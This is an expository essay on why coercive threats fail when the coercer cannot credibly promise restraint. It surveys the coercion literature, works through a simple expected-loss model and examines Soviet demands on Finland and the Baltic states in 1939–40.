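# Why coercion fails when the stronger side cannot promise restraint

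## Why a threat needs a promise to go with it

In coercion, one state (the coercer) tries to make another (the target) do something, or not do it, by threatening harm that the target can avoid by complying. Governments use coercion because it can get them what they want with less loss than war. If a threat of sanctions, a blockade or an air campaign works, they don't have to carry it out. Much of the modern study of coercion goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling and his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). In its second chapter, "The Art of Commitment", Schelling observed that the warning "One more step and I shoot" deters an intruder only if he also understands the unspoken assurance "And if you stop I won't." Without that assurance, the intruder expects to be shot whether or not he stops, so he has no reason to stop.

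An assurance is the coercer's promise, stated or implied, that if the target complies, the coercer will not punish it or demand more. Threats and assurances both depend on credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the coercer is to do what it says. Because credibility is a matter of what the target believes, even a sincere coercer can lack it.

Coercion needs an assurance because it works on the other side's choices, whereas a state using brute force takes what it wants. For coercion to work, as Schelling put it in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the violence has to be "avoidable by accommodation." Not every threat meets this test. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) recalls that a senior American official was asked, at the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, what lesson Iran should draw from the war. "Take a number," the official replied. Iranian leaders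 could well have believed the threat, but he had not told them how to avoid being attacked.

An assurance is also different from a reward. Pauly treats lifting sanctions as the end of a punishment, although writers on "carrots and sticks" often count it as a carrot. Nor is an assurance a general declaration of goodwill, because the coercer has to convince the target both that it will do harm if the target refuses and that it won't if the target complies.

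### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion that aims to stop the target from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term, aims to make the target give something up or change what it is doing. Schelling explained the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat, and there will be no crash unless someone else decides to drive into him. A driver who wants to make the parked car move has a harder job. He must approach so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the collision, but still leave that driver enough time to move.

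Both the deterrer and the compeller must give the other side an assurance, but the deterrer can give his by doing nothing. Each day that the target stays behind the line and the deterrer holds his fire is further evidence that he will keep his promise. The compeller has no such opportunity. "Move back a mile and I won't shoot" also promises that he will not "try again for a second mile", and the target has to decide about the first mile before it can learn whether he will keep that promise. Schelling could think of only one thing that might demonstrate such a promise in advance, a long record of having kept similar ones.

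Compellent demands are also vaguer than deterrent ones. "Stop where you are" is a complete instruction, whereas "go back" leaves open how far. It was clear what the Western garrison in Berlin was there to resist. Had Western forces gone to the relief of Budapest during the Hungarian rising of 1956, hoping that the Soviet Union would give way, nobody could have known whether they would stop at the city, at Hungary's border, or somewhere beyond it. The coercer may not know either. Schelling noted that a coercive campaign changes the situation it began in, and that the government running it is tempted to revise its aims halfway through. Even a sincere promise to stop at a certain point may therefore no longer hold a month later.

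To be believed, a compeller often has to begin the punishment, so it promises to stop doing something rather than to refrain from it. It must be able to stop or reverse the action, or the target gains nothing by complying. When compliance is slow, as with a demand for years of good behaviour, neither side can fulfil its part of the bargain immediately. The compeller will then want a pledge, a hostage, or the ability to resume the punishment, and that ability is exactly what worries the target.

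Deterrence has this problem too, though to a much lesser degree than compellence. A state that expects to be attacked whatever it does will see a deterrent threat as a reason to strike first. For this reason, Schelling thought that, within deterrence, the need for believable assurances was clearest in discussions of surprise attack.

### What a target may fear

A target can fully believe a threat and still refuse the demand. It may find the demand worse than the punishment. Few governments, for example, will agree to their own removal to avoid being bombed. Even when the demand is bearable, three fears can lead the target to refuse.

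One fear is that the coercer will punish the target even if it complies. According to Pauly, many scholars took assurances for granted because they reasoned that punishment also hurts the coercer, which would have no reason to carry it out once it had what it asked for. He offers several reasons to doubt such assurances. The diplomacy may be a cover, as in 1941, when Japan went on sending diplomats to negotiate with the United States after Tokyo had decided on war. Or the coercer may want to influence other audiences. During the *Mayaguez* crisis of 1975, when Cambodian forces had seized an American merchant ship, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, as a lesson to anyone else who might take hostages.

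Coercion can fail in this way even when the coercer acts in good faith. If the same sanctions punish a weapons programme and human rights abuses, a government that gives up the weapons gets no relief. Schelling had met this problem at home, where his vague threats of anger lost all effect on one child when a second child pointed out that he was already angry. A coercer can also lose control of its own side. In 1757 the British garrison of Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, surrendered to the French on agreed terms and set out for a nearby British fort. France's Native allies attacked the retreating column. They had travelled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, and the terms denied it to them. Pauly attributes the bloodshed to a quarrel between allies, not to a French trick. Finally, a confession can make matters worse, because a state that admits to a secret programme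 in order to comply may persuade the coercer that there is more to find.

The second fear is that the coercer will keep to the letter of the bargain and then demand something else, as blackmailers do. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) puts this fear at the centre of its account, in which the target considers how likely the coercer is to leave it alone after it complies. The paper disagrees with *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), which explains weak states' defiance by their concern for reputation: a state that yields once looks like easy prey, so it fights to discourage the next demand. Cebul and colleagues think the explanation can be simpler. If the target expects intolerable demands to follow whatever it does now, it gains nothing by yielding and may as well hold on to what it has. Resistance then makes sense even for a government with no hope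 of deterring anyone.

A third fear is that the concession itself may leave the target weaker. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it lost the border fortifications there. Pauly adds a slower example. Under a trade agreement of 1876, Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, came to rely on American buyers for its sugar. When the agreement was up for renewal, Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. In such cases, the coercer's moderate intentions now offer little reassurance, because the bargain changes what it will be able to demand later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it. The two examples show that the fear can be well founded. They don't show that it makes threats fail or leads states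 to fight, since Czechoslovakia gave way and Hawaii had signed a commercial treaty.

Scholars disagree about which of these fears to call an assurance problem. Pauly reserves the term for the first, the fear of being punished even after complying, and argues that it comes before the others because a government that expects to be hit tomorrow regardless has little reason to think about its bargaining position in ten years. Cebul and colleagues use the term more broadly. They treat the commitment problem as an especially stark form of the assurance problem, which also arises when the disputed issue does not affect the balance of power. The broader usage is more convenient because frightened governments rarely separate these fears, but the fears call for different remedies. If a coercer has tied five demands to one set of sanctions, separating them may reassure a government that fears being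 punished anyway, but it does not help a government that must hand over its fortresses and would be weaker in later bargaining.

The fear at work differs between historical cases. Pauly finds that Iraqi leaders concluded during the 1990s that no amount of compliance would get sanctions lifted, which is a nearly pure case of the first fear. He attributes Finland's decision to fight the Soviet Union in 1939 to concern about what a reputation for yielding would bring. A target may still comply while it has these fears. Conceding is always something of a gamble, and a government will accept worse odds when the threatened punishment is more severe.

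### Neglect in the Cold War, and the return of the question

Schelling warned in 1966 that Western strategists were apt to forget the assurance that goes with a threat, because they dealt mainly with deterrence, and deterrent threats usually imply the assurance without stating it. They then neglected it for several decades. Their most pressing problem was how to make threats believable, above all the American threat to use nuclear weapons to defend allies in Europe, even though this would invite retaliation. According to Pauly, Schelling's own chapter led them to this focus because it dealt chiefly with threats that a country might prefer not to carry out, and the scholars he inspired kept the same focus.

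Each superpower could destroy the other, and Cebul and colleagues argue that under those conditions even an unspoken promise to leave a compliant opponent alone seemed entirely believable. The superpowers did not need to trust each other, because a state that breaks a bargain with a rough equal can expect retaliation. A weak state that has yielded to a strong one cannot retaliate in this way.

The Korean War shows that the problem persisted. In the autumn of 1950 the United States wanted to keep China out of the fighting, and the two countries were not even roughly equal in power. Cebul and colleagues cite Thomas Christensen, who argues that once American forces had crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea on 7 October, Mao considered a wider war inevitable and dismissed the promises of restraint that followed. Threat-centred theories did little to explain this failure of deterrence, the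 kind of coercion in which assurances are supposed to come easily.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no equal and turned from deterring a rival to trying to change the behaviour of much weaker governments, often without success. Saddam Hussein defied American demands in 1990–91 and again in 2002–03, Slobodan Milošević refused to withdraw Serbian troops from Kosovo in 1999 until NATO bombed, and North Korea kept its nuclear programme through decades of pressure. These results were very odd if credible threats made coercion work, because the United States could do enormous damage to any of these states at little risk to itself and had repeatedly shown that it was willing to.

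Some scholars answered that the threats were less believable than they looked. Perhaps using force required so little sacrifice from Washington that threatening it no longer showed much determination, or perhaps foreign leaders misjudged American power and will. Cebul and colleagues proposed instead that the threats were believable but the assurances were not, partly because a state strong enough to win a war easily can also easily threaten another. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma: steps that make a threat more credible make the matching assurance less so. The failures alone are not enough to choose between these explanations. Leaders may refuse because they think the coercer is bluffing, because they cannot accept the demand, or because they expect another demand to follow, and telling these reasons apart takes evidence of what they believed at the time.

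It is clearer that governments continued to emphasize threats far more than assurances. Pauly counted the threats and coercive assurances in the National Security Strategy documents that American administrations have published since 1987, and found on average thirteen times as many threats. The count is crude, since a president would hardly use a strategy document to negotiate with Iran, but so large a gap is difficult to explain by the type of document alone.

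A growing lead in artificial intelligence would make promises of restraint harder to trust, because the leader would be stronger when the time came to keep its promise than when it made it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the possibility that a small American lead compounds into a much larger one and that rival governments come to fear for their survival. Promises that the United States made under today's constraints might then count for little, since those constraints would have loosened. Whether the lead is growing is open to dispute. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, with roughly seven times the computing capacity, while an expert quoted by Chan and Castillo (2026) in *As the world debates the risks of AI* calls the gap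 between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile." Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), doubts that any single leap will let one side impose its will on the other; he expects AI that far surpasses human abilities to arrive unevenly, in many small steps. But he allows that governments will act on what they believe about the balance, and that a government which expects a sudden leap may be tempted to attack its rival's AI programme before the leap comes.

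## How more power can strengthen a threat and weaken a promise

A coercer's strength can undermine its promises even when nobody expects the balance of power to change. Models in which one side is gaining on the other include a further reason for distrust, but the basic argument doesn't depend on it. This section therefore assumes that the coercer will be exactly as strong after the dispute as before it.

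The target has two prospects to compare. If it complies, it loses what the coercer is demanding now (call this loss x), and it runs some chance, q, of facing further demands that would cost it another L. If it refuses, it runs some chance, t, of a punishment that would cost it W, counting everything it would lose in the fighting and afterwards. A government that simply weighs its expected losses will comply if

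x + qL < tW

Here t is the credibility of the threat, and 1 − q is the credibility of the assurance, meaning the chance that the coercer will leave a compliant target alone. Cebul and colleagues argue, in words rather than symbols, that power raises both t and q, because a state that expects to win a war is more willing to punish refusal and to demand more from a target that complies. More power therefore makes refusal more dangerous and compliance less rewarding.

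The figures below are illustrative, chosen to show how the balance between threat and promise can shift. The demand is modest (x = 0.2). The target would lose three times as much from later demands (L = 0.6) and a little more than that from punishment (W = 0.7, except in the last row).

| Coercer | t | q | Loss from complying | Loss from refusing | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.14 | Refuses |
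| Stronger | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | Complies |
| Overwhelming | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.665 | Refuses |
| Overwhelming, W = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.855 | Complies |

The target refuses the weak coercer because the threat is probably a bluff, and obeys the stronger one because the threat is probably real. It refuses the overwhelming coercer even though it fully expects to be punished, because it expects compliance to leave it even worse off. This last refusal depends heavily on how far q rises. The target refuses only if q is above about 0.78, so it would have complied had q risen only to 0.7. It would also comply if the punishment were harsher. With W at 0.9, it would do so even if it were certain that more demands would follow.

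More power can therefore make coercion either more or less likely to succeed, as Cebul and colleagues acknowledge. They take no position on which effect is usually larger, and they doubt that anyone can say in advance when extra power will begin to hurt a coercer. Under the inequality, extra power hurts the coercer when L times the rise in q is greater than W times the rise in t. Once the target is nearly sure that the coercer will punish a refusal, t has little room left to rise. This suggests that extra power is most likely to hurt the very strongest coercers, provided that the target still had some trust in them to lose. But a stronger coercer can usually inflict a heavier punishment too, which raises W and helps the coercer.

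A coercer that wants to keep its power needs a way to lower q without lowering t. Cebul and colleagues suggest a reputation for restraint, a record of keeping to settlements and not pressing targets that have complied. Such a record is evidence of limited aims. It also gives the coercer something to lose, because if it exploits this target, the next one will be less willing to comply. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then bound Germany into a series of treaties, which helped delay an alliance between France and Russia. Bismarck was reassuring his neighbours in general rather than backing up a particular demand, and his successors undid the effect. The case therefore shows that a very strong state can acquire such a reputation, but it is weaker evidence that the reputation helps a threat succeed.

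### Why fight a losing war?

The target in the third row is choosing a war that it will probably lose. It could give way now and fight later if the coercer came back, and waiting would not weaken it because the balance of power is fixed. But it would be giving up 0.2 for a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a war with an expected loss of 0.665, and that chance is worth only about 0.07. These numbers illustrate the reasoning of Cebul and colleagues.

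Sechser, by contrast, thinks weak states resist to protect their reputations. In Sechser's account, later demands depend partly on how the target behaves, because the coercer doesn't know how much the target is willing to suffer and learns from its response. A target would have no reputational motive to resist if the coercer already knew its resolve, or if the war would end its existence as a state. In the account of Cebul and colleagues, later demands depend on the coercer's strength and aims, so the target might refuse even in those two cases.

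Most refusals fit both accounts. A government that says it must make a stand may hope to deter the next demand, or may expect that demand whatever it does. To tell which, a historian would need to find out whether its leaders thought fighting would change the coercer's later behaviour. Sechser's example is Finland's defiance of the Soviet Union in 1939.

### How much to demand

The demand in the table stays at 0.2, but a coercer could adjust its demand to suit its position. The overwhelming coercer in the third row could have got 0.125, the most its target would give up, by asking for less. Or it could have still asked for 0.2 and given the target something worth 0.075 in return. Smaller demands and side payments are the two remedies in Sechser's 2010 article. If they are available, then to explain why coercion fails we still have to explain why strong coercers don't use them.

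*A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a later book chapter by Sechser, sets out the bargaining in its simplest form. The target holds an item worth 1, and the coercer demands a share of it. If the target refuses, the two fight a war for the whole item. The coercer wins with probability p, and the target loses c in the fighting whoever wins. The target therefore expects to be left with 1 − p − c after a war, so it will accept any demand up to p + c. A coercer that knows c demands exactly p + c and gets it, so war never happens. A stronger coercer has a higher p and gets a larger share, but its threats succeed no more often than a weaker coercer's, because each demands the most the target will accept.

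Trouble starts when the coercer doesn't know c. Suppose that war costs a tough target only a, and an irresolute one a larger amount, b. (A country with a tiny army may still be tough in this sense.) The coercer can demand p + a, which either kind of target will accept, or take a chance on p + b, which only an irresolute target will accept. If war costs the coercer k, it gambles when the probability that the target is tough is below

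(b − a) / (b + k)

As an illustration, if p = 0.5, a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the safe demand is 0.6 and the risky one is 0.8. The coercer makes the risky demand if it thinks the target is more likely to be irresolute than tough.

Sechser then adds the possibility of a second dispute over another item. Let d be the value today of that second item, discounted for delay and for the chance that no second dispute will arise. An irresolute target that gave up 0.8 in the first dispute would reveal that it was irresolute and face a demand for 0.8 again. If it fought, the coercer would think it was tough and demand only 0.6 next time. The largest demand the irresolute target will accept in the first dispute therefore falls to p + b − d(b − a), which is 0.7 if d is 0.5. The 0.1 reduction compensates the target for the damage to its reputation from yielding. If the coercer understands this, it demands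 0.7, or demands 0.8 and gives back 0.1, and the irresolute target complies.

A target's concern for its reputation thus reduces how much a coercer can extract, but it does not by itself make war more likely in this model, because the cut-off below which the coercer gambles is the same with two disputes as with one. The concern causes wars only if the coercer misjudges it, and Sechser argued in 2010 that strong states are especially prone to this mistake. In the 2010 model, as Debs (2024) describes it in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, the mistake arises because the weaker side thinks a second dispute is more likely than the stronger side does, and this disagreement grows with the gap in power. In the illustration, if the target puts d at 0.5 and the coercer puts it at 0.1, the coercer will ask for 0.78, thinking that it has made enough allowance, and even an irresolute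 target will fight.

The later chapter offers a second reason why strong coercers fail, one that requires no mistake. More power reduces the coercer's cost of war and increases the target's. Sechser assumes that a and b grow in the same proportion, so the gap between them widens. The coercer then has more to gain by finding out which kind of target it faces and less to lose if the target fights. Suppose that p rises to 0.6, a to 0.12 and b to 0.36, while k falls to 0.04. The coercer now gambles whenever the chance of meeting a tough target is below 0.6, up from 0.5. On Sechser's assumption that every prior chance of toughness is equally likely, the share of first demands that fail rises from 12.5 to 18 per cent. Yet the coercer is better off on average than it was when it was weaker. A poor success rate is therefore weak evidence that power is a handicap, because a state that loses less when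 a demand fails will demand more.

By the same logic, coercers should succeed more often against targets known to be tough, because they will ask such targets for very little. Yielding to a small demand need not damage a target's reputation, since both tough and irresolute governments would have yielded.

Debs finds the 2010 argument tenuous because he sees no clear reason why the weaker state should think future disputes more likely than the stronger one does. Standard models of reputation suggest, if anything, that a strong state with commitments worldwide should worry more about seeming soft. That thinking lay behind the American fear during the Cold War that one country's fall to communism would bring down others. Debs also has a more general objection, which applies to Cebul and colleagues too. In his own two-period model, the coercer can raise its demands after learning that the target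 is irresolute, so its assurances are worthless. The target foresees this and insists on better terms in the first period. Debs finds that war is exactly as likely as it would be if the coercer could bind itself.

This is a serious objection to any claim that a lack of credible assurances is enough to cause war. But it assumes the coercer can compensate the target immediately and in full, by an amount both sides can work out. A demand to dismantle a weapons programme or hand over a leader may be hard to reduce slightly. A government that has just mobilised its army to obtain a concession may also find it politically awkward to compensate the target for it. The coercer must also be unable to take the compensation back later, because otherwise the target would still be relying on a doubtful promise.

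Debs thinks that great inequality of power does cause war, but through a different mechanism. In his model, a round of fighting either settles the dispute permanently or ends in stalemate, and a permanent settlement is more likely when the sides are more unequal. A strong coercer that is unsure how well the target can fight is tempted to make a harsh offer and risk war, hoping the target will collapse and never have to be bargained with again. The target may refuse, hoping to survive the first attack and wear down the coercer's will to fight. Debs interprets the Pacific War of 1941–45 this way. In this account, the strong state's ambition causes the war, and a more believable promise would not have prevented it unless that state had also given up the prospect of a quick victory.

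### When an assurance is needed at all

Every coercive threat implies an assurance, but a coercer must sometimes go out of its way to give one. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus (2017) model when this is necessary. Their model starts from the observation that each side in a dispute usually prefers a range of settlements to war. Within that range, a threat is useful in almost any circumstances. By persuading the other side that it will fight rather than accept less, a state raises its minimum terms and gets a better deal. An assurance that it will not attack lowers those terms, so a state has reason to offer one only if war would follow without it.

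That happens under two conditions. One is an expected shift in power. The other is that the available compromises are worth too little to the parties. Suppose a disputed city loses so much value when divided that half of it is worth only 0.4 to either state, and no other division is practical. The coercer expects a war to be worth 0.5 to it, and the target expects 0.2. The target would settle for half, but the coercer would rather fight. If the coercer's leader publicly promises to settle for half, and would lose political support worth 0.2 by attacking anyway, war is worth only 0.3 to him. His promise is then believable, because he does better by accepting the division.

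This loss of support is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public threat or promise. Cebul and colleagues question whether such costs are large enough to matter so much, though they cite Levy and colleagues (2015), who found that leaders do incur them when they enter a conflict after promising to stay out. They also think that the model accounts for the target's fears only indirectly.

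The two accounts have different implications for policy. Cebul and colleagues argue that coercion always needs a believable assurance as well as a believable threat, and that a strong state should work to make its assurances believed. Kydd and McManus argue that an assurance reduces the state's bargaining power, so a state that could have had a settlement anyway gives up some of that power and gains nothing. This may partly explain why governments issue so many more threats than assurances. It would be a poor excuse for a government that has misjudged how close its target is to fighting, and judging by the models of Sechser and Debs, such misjudgements are common when information is scarce.

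### Pauly's assurance dilemma

Pauly puts the fear of punishment despite compliance ahead of the fear of later demands. Let s be the chance that the coercer punishes a target that has complied. If the target ignores anything that may come later, it complies only if x is less than (t − s)W. The threat therefore works only to the extent that complying lowers the target's chance of being punished. With t at 0.95 and s at 0.9, a punishment of 0.7 can extract only a concession worth less than 0.035. Raising the punishment to 0.9, which was enough to secure compliance in the last row of the table, lifts this limit only to 0.045, because the target is likely to be punished whether or not it complies.

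Pauly's assurance dilemma is that steps that raise t also tend to raise s. A government that masses troops on a border shows that it is serious, but it would also mass them if it had already decided to invade. To strengthen sanctions, it may recruit other states, or win over domestic groups by writing their grievances into the law. Each new partner adds pressure but may make different demands of the target. Pauly ranks the members of such a coalition by how much they demand. Those satisfied with less than the leading coercer will go along with any deal it strikes. Those that want more are potential spoilers, who may keep punishing the target after it has met the leader's terms.

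Part of the coercer's own government may undermine its promises. In 2017 the United States Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions imposed on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election. The law made it harder for a president to let Russia off, which also made a president's promise of relief less credible. A coercer also cannot always predict what it will want later. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees under an agreement that gave it access to $6 billion of its frozen oil revenue, which went to Qatar for supervised release. Before Iran had drawn on any of it, Hamas, the Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. Iran had kept its side of the agreement, but the money had become tied to another dispute.

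The concession itself can cause a further loss of control if the target's confession persuades the coercer that its original terms were too lenient. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls the target's predicament the "cheater's dilemma".

All this concerns what a coercer does, whereas Cebul and colleagues focus on how strong it is. Pauly treats relative power as one case of his dilemma, in which growing strength makes a coercer's threat steadily more believable and its promise of restraint steadily less so. But he is mainly interested in moments when a coercer takes a step to strengthen its threat and loses some control over whether it will punish. A state of middling power can lose that control by assembling an unruly coalition, and a superpower can keep it by limiting negotiations to a few people. Max Abrahms's work on terrorism, which Cebul and colleagues discuss, supports this distinction. Terrorist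 groups are far weaker than the governments they threaten, so superior power can't explain why governments doubt their promises. Governments doubt them because they infer from the extreme violence that the groups' aims must be extreme too.

Strengthening a threat tends strongly to weaken the promise of restraint, but there are exceptions. Pauly sometimes states the dilemma as though there were none, but his own mechanisms allow for them. For example, a government can send a warship that it alone commands and can recall the next day, which may make its threat more believable while leaving it fully able to stop. Cebul and colleagues likewise argue that a reputation for restraint strengthens assurances without weakening threats. The remedies Pauly recommends are attempts to create such exceptions.

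He recommends three measures. A coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting one brings the target some relief. It can keep potential spoilers out of the negotiations or buy their consent. It can also show the target how much it already knows, so that a confession will not come as a shock, just as a suspect under interrogation is more willing to admit what investigators can already prove. The first two take political effort that a government intending to attack would be unlikely to make, so they are evidence of sincerity as well as practical safeguards.

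Pauly argues that these measures suit the problem better than Sechser's side payments, because payments do not reduce the target's suspicion. He also points out that weak states sometimes make concessions to coercers that remain stronger than they are, which would be hard to explain if superior power alone made assurances worthless. However, his remedies mainly reduce s. A coercer that has separated its demands, silenced its spoilers and learned all the target's secrets fully controls whether it punishes, and it can use that control to make another demand later.

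## Soviet demands on Finland and the Baltic states, 1939-1940

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from four small neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed, and by August 1940 the Soviet Union had annexed all three. Finland refused, fought a war and lost about a tenth of its land, but it kept its government and its army. Because the Soviet Union made similar demands of all four within a few weeks, the episode allows an unusually direct comparison between complying and refusing.

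The demands followed the pact that Germany and the Soviet Union signed on 23 August 1939. In a secret protocol, the two governments assigned Finland, Estonia and Latvia to the Soviet sphere of influence, and in September they added most of Lithuania. None of the four could expect German help, and Britain and France had just failed to save Poland. The Red Army had occupied its eastern half.

### What Stalin asked of Finland

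Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet premier and foreign minister, pointed out in a speech during the talks that Finland had 3.65 million people, hardly more than Leningrad. When war came, the Red Army attacked with more than 400,000 men and over 2,000 tanks. The Finns could field about 300,000 men but only a few dozen tanks.

The talks opened in Moscow on 12 October. The Soviet side first proposed to the Finnish delegate, J. K. Paasikivi, a mutual assistance pact like those the Baltic states had just signed, but soon dropped the idea. Two days later Stalin and Molotov gave him their terms in a memorandum to the Finnish government, *Меморандум правительства СССР правительству Финляндии* (1939). They complained that the frontier ran only 32 kilometres from Leningrad, within range of heavy guns, and wanted to be able to close the Gulf of Finland with gunfire from both shores. They therefore asked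 for a 30-year lease on the port of Hanko, at the mouth of the gulf, where they would keep up to 5,000 troops. Finland was also to cede several islands, the southern part of the Karelian Isthmus and a piece of the Arctic coast, 2,761 square kilometres in all, and both countries were to dismantle their fortifications on the isthmus. In return the Soviet Union offered about 5,500 square kilometres of its own territory further north.

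Stalin offered Finland twice as much land as he asked for. But Finnish officials objected that they would be giving up densely populated land of great military importance for land that had none, according to *The Development of Finnish—Soviet Relations During the Autumn of 1939* (1940), a collection of documents that the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland published during the war to put its case abroad. The foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, told the American minister in Helsinki that the territory on offer was mostly barren marsh. Stalin was offering a side payment, the remedy Sechser recommends, but it was a poor match for what Finland would lose, because the extra land would not have made the country easier to defend if he made further demands.

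The Finns did bargain, offering on 23 October four of the smaller islands or island groups and a strip of the isthmus that would have moved the frontier back 13 kilometres. In early November they added more of the isthmus, part of the Arctic coast and, finally, the southern part of Suursaari, the main island in dispute. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt) to the Secretary of State* (Steinhardt, 1939) reports that the Finnish envoy in Moscow believed his government's offer would put the frontier 60 kilometres from Leningrad and that the two sides could finish quickly if the Soviet Union gave up Hanko. Molotov had not given it up, although Laurence Steinhardt, the American ambassador, thought he had just done so because he appeared to have left Hanko out of his speech. Molotov later offered to buy the port instead of leasing it, or to take some islands beside it, and he dropped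 the demand to dismantle the fortifications. The Finns still refused to allow a base, and their delegation left Moscow on 13 November.

On 26 November the Soviet government falsely accused Finnish gunners of shelling its troops at the border village of Mainila. It renounced the two countries' non-aggression treaty on the 28th and invaded on the 30th.

### Fear of the next demand, or doubt about the threat?

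Finnish leaders had good reason to distrust Soviet promises. The non-aggression treaty was supposed to run until the end of 1945. On 17 September, the day the Red Army entered Poland, Molotov had promised to respect Finland's neutrality. He had given the Baltic states a similar promise shortly before demanding bases from them. In a speech on 1 November, Erkko asked what would guarantee a new treaty if the Soviet Union did not observe those already in force.

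On 12 October Molotov assured Steinhardt that the proposed arrangement would not impair Finland's independence in the slightest, and cited the new Baltic treaties as evidence of Soviet respect for small countries. Erkko took some comfort from this, telling his American contact that the promise meant more because Molotov had made it to the United States and not to Finland. But the Baltic treaties worried him instead of reassuring him. Schoenfeld (1939), in *The Minister in Finland (Schoenfeld) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Erkko had already ruled out any discussion along Baltic lines. A week later Schoenfeld found him well aware that the Soviet side might keep enlarging its aims during the talks. Erkko was still undecided on 18 November, when he told Schoenfeld that much depended on whether Moscow wanted control of Finland or had "less extreme purposes."

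The same telegrams contain strong evidence that Erkko doubted the threat. In late October, Schoenfeld noted that Erkko was fairly hopeful of an agreement, largely because he did not think the Russians would use force. Erkko had heard that the Red Army was short of transport, supplies and equipment even during its peaceful entry into Estonia. Foreign observers made the same mistake. A *New York Times* correspondent in Moscow wrote, in a report held by the National Library of New Zealand, that the Soviet Union clearly did not intend to invade.

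Erkko voiced his distrust of Soviet promises in public, where he was also appealing for sympathy, and his doubts about the threat in private. He may have wanted to appear calm in front of an American diplomat, but a foreign minister gains little by admitting that he is counting on the other side not to attack, so his private remarks deserve more weight. Disagreements within the Finnish leadership also suggest that doubts about the threat made Finland less willing to concede. Paasikivi and Marshal Gustaf Mannerheim, who would command the army, took the danger of war more seriously than Erkko did, and both favoured larger concessions. The government became more flexible once war was close. On 29 November it offered to pull its troops on the isthmus back far enough that nobody could say they threatened Leningrad, and after the attack it offered to make new proposals.

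The Finns were willing to give up small islands and the land nearest Leningrad, but they refused to dismantle their fortifications, accept a frontier close to the port city of Viipuri, or let Soviet troops into Hanko, behind their main defences. Any of the concessions they refused would have left them weaker in a later dispute. Hanko was also a matter of principle for a neutral country, since a Soviet base there could draw Finland into a war between the great powers. Doubt about the threat doesn't explain why the Finns offered some concessions and refused others. The most plausible reading is that they dared to refuse because they thought Stalin would probably not attack, and chose what to refuse so that they could still resist the next demand.

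Sechser puts more of the blame on Stalin's overconfidence. In his account, Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad and preferred to avoid war, but he moved little from his original terms because he didn't believe the Finns would dare to resist. Sechser also argues that Finland cared about the reputation it would acquire by yielding. The record supports his account of Stalin better than his claim about Finland's reputation. Erkko expected that Soviet demands might grow, but the telegrams don't show that he hoped a refusal would discourage them.

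Molotov's speech had also made it harder for the Soviet government to settle, because it made the terms public. Both governments had kept them secret until then, partly because the Finns feared that publicity would turn the dispute into a question of Soviet prestige. Schoenfeld reported that by 24 November the Finnish government was looking for a way to let the Soviets save face but could not find one.

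### The war and the peace of March 1940

On 2 December the Soviet government signed a treaty with a "Democratic Republic of Finland" that it had just set up under Otto Kuusinen, a Finnish communist who lived in Moscow. It refused to deal with the government in Helsinki, whose army held out through the winter. The war killed about 25,000 Finns and, by the estimate Sechser cites, perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. In late January Stalin signalled that he would negotiate with Helsinki after all. In February the Red Army broke through the main Finnish line on the isthmus, and the two governments signed a peace treaty on 12 March.

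| | Soviet demand, October 1939 | Last Finnish offer, November 1939 | Peace treaty, March 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karelian Isthmus | Southern part | A smaller strip near Leningrad | All of it, including Viipuri |
| Hanko | 30-year lease | Nothing | 30-year lease |
| Islands in the gulf | Suursaari, Koivisto and several smaller ones | The smaller ones and southern Suursaari | All of those demanded |
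| Arctic coast | Western part of the Fishermen's Peninsula | Part of that area | Western part of the peninsula |
| Other land | None | None | North of Lake Ladoga, and around Salla |
| Soviet land in return | About 5,500 sq km | Compensation to be agreed | None |

Finland gave up roughly 35,000 square kilometres, more than twelve times what Stalin had first asked for, and more than 400,000 people lost their homes. If he would have been satisfied with his October terms, Finland made a very serious mistake by refusing them.

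The Finns accepted the harsher terms with no better guarantee than they had had in the autumn, and after losing the defences that had made refusal possible. But they now knew that Stalin would use force, and further fighting might have ended in the occupation of the whole country. The peace also offered some assurance. By abandoning Kuusinen and signing with Helsinki, Stalin showed that he was prepared, at least for the moment, to leave an independent Finnish government in place.

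### What compliance brought the Baltic states

Estonia signed a pact with the Soviet Union on 28 September 1939, after Molotov told its foreign minister that the Soviet Union would otherwise use force. Latvia followed on 5 October and Lithuania on 10 October. Estonia and Latvia each accepted up to 25,000 Soviet troops, more than Estonia's peacetime army, and Lithuania accepted up to 20,000. In return, the Soviet government promised not to interfere with the three states' sovereignty or their political and economic systems. Lithuania also received the city of Vilnius, which the Red Army had just taken from Poland.

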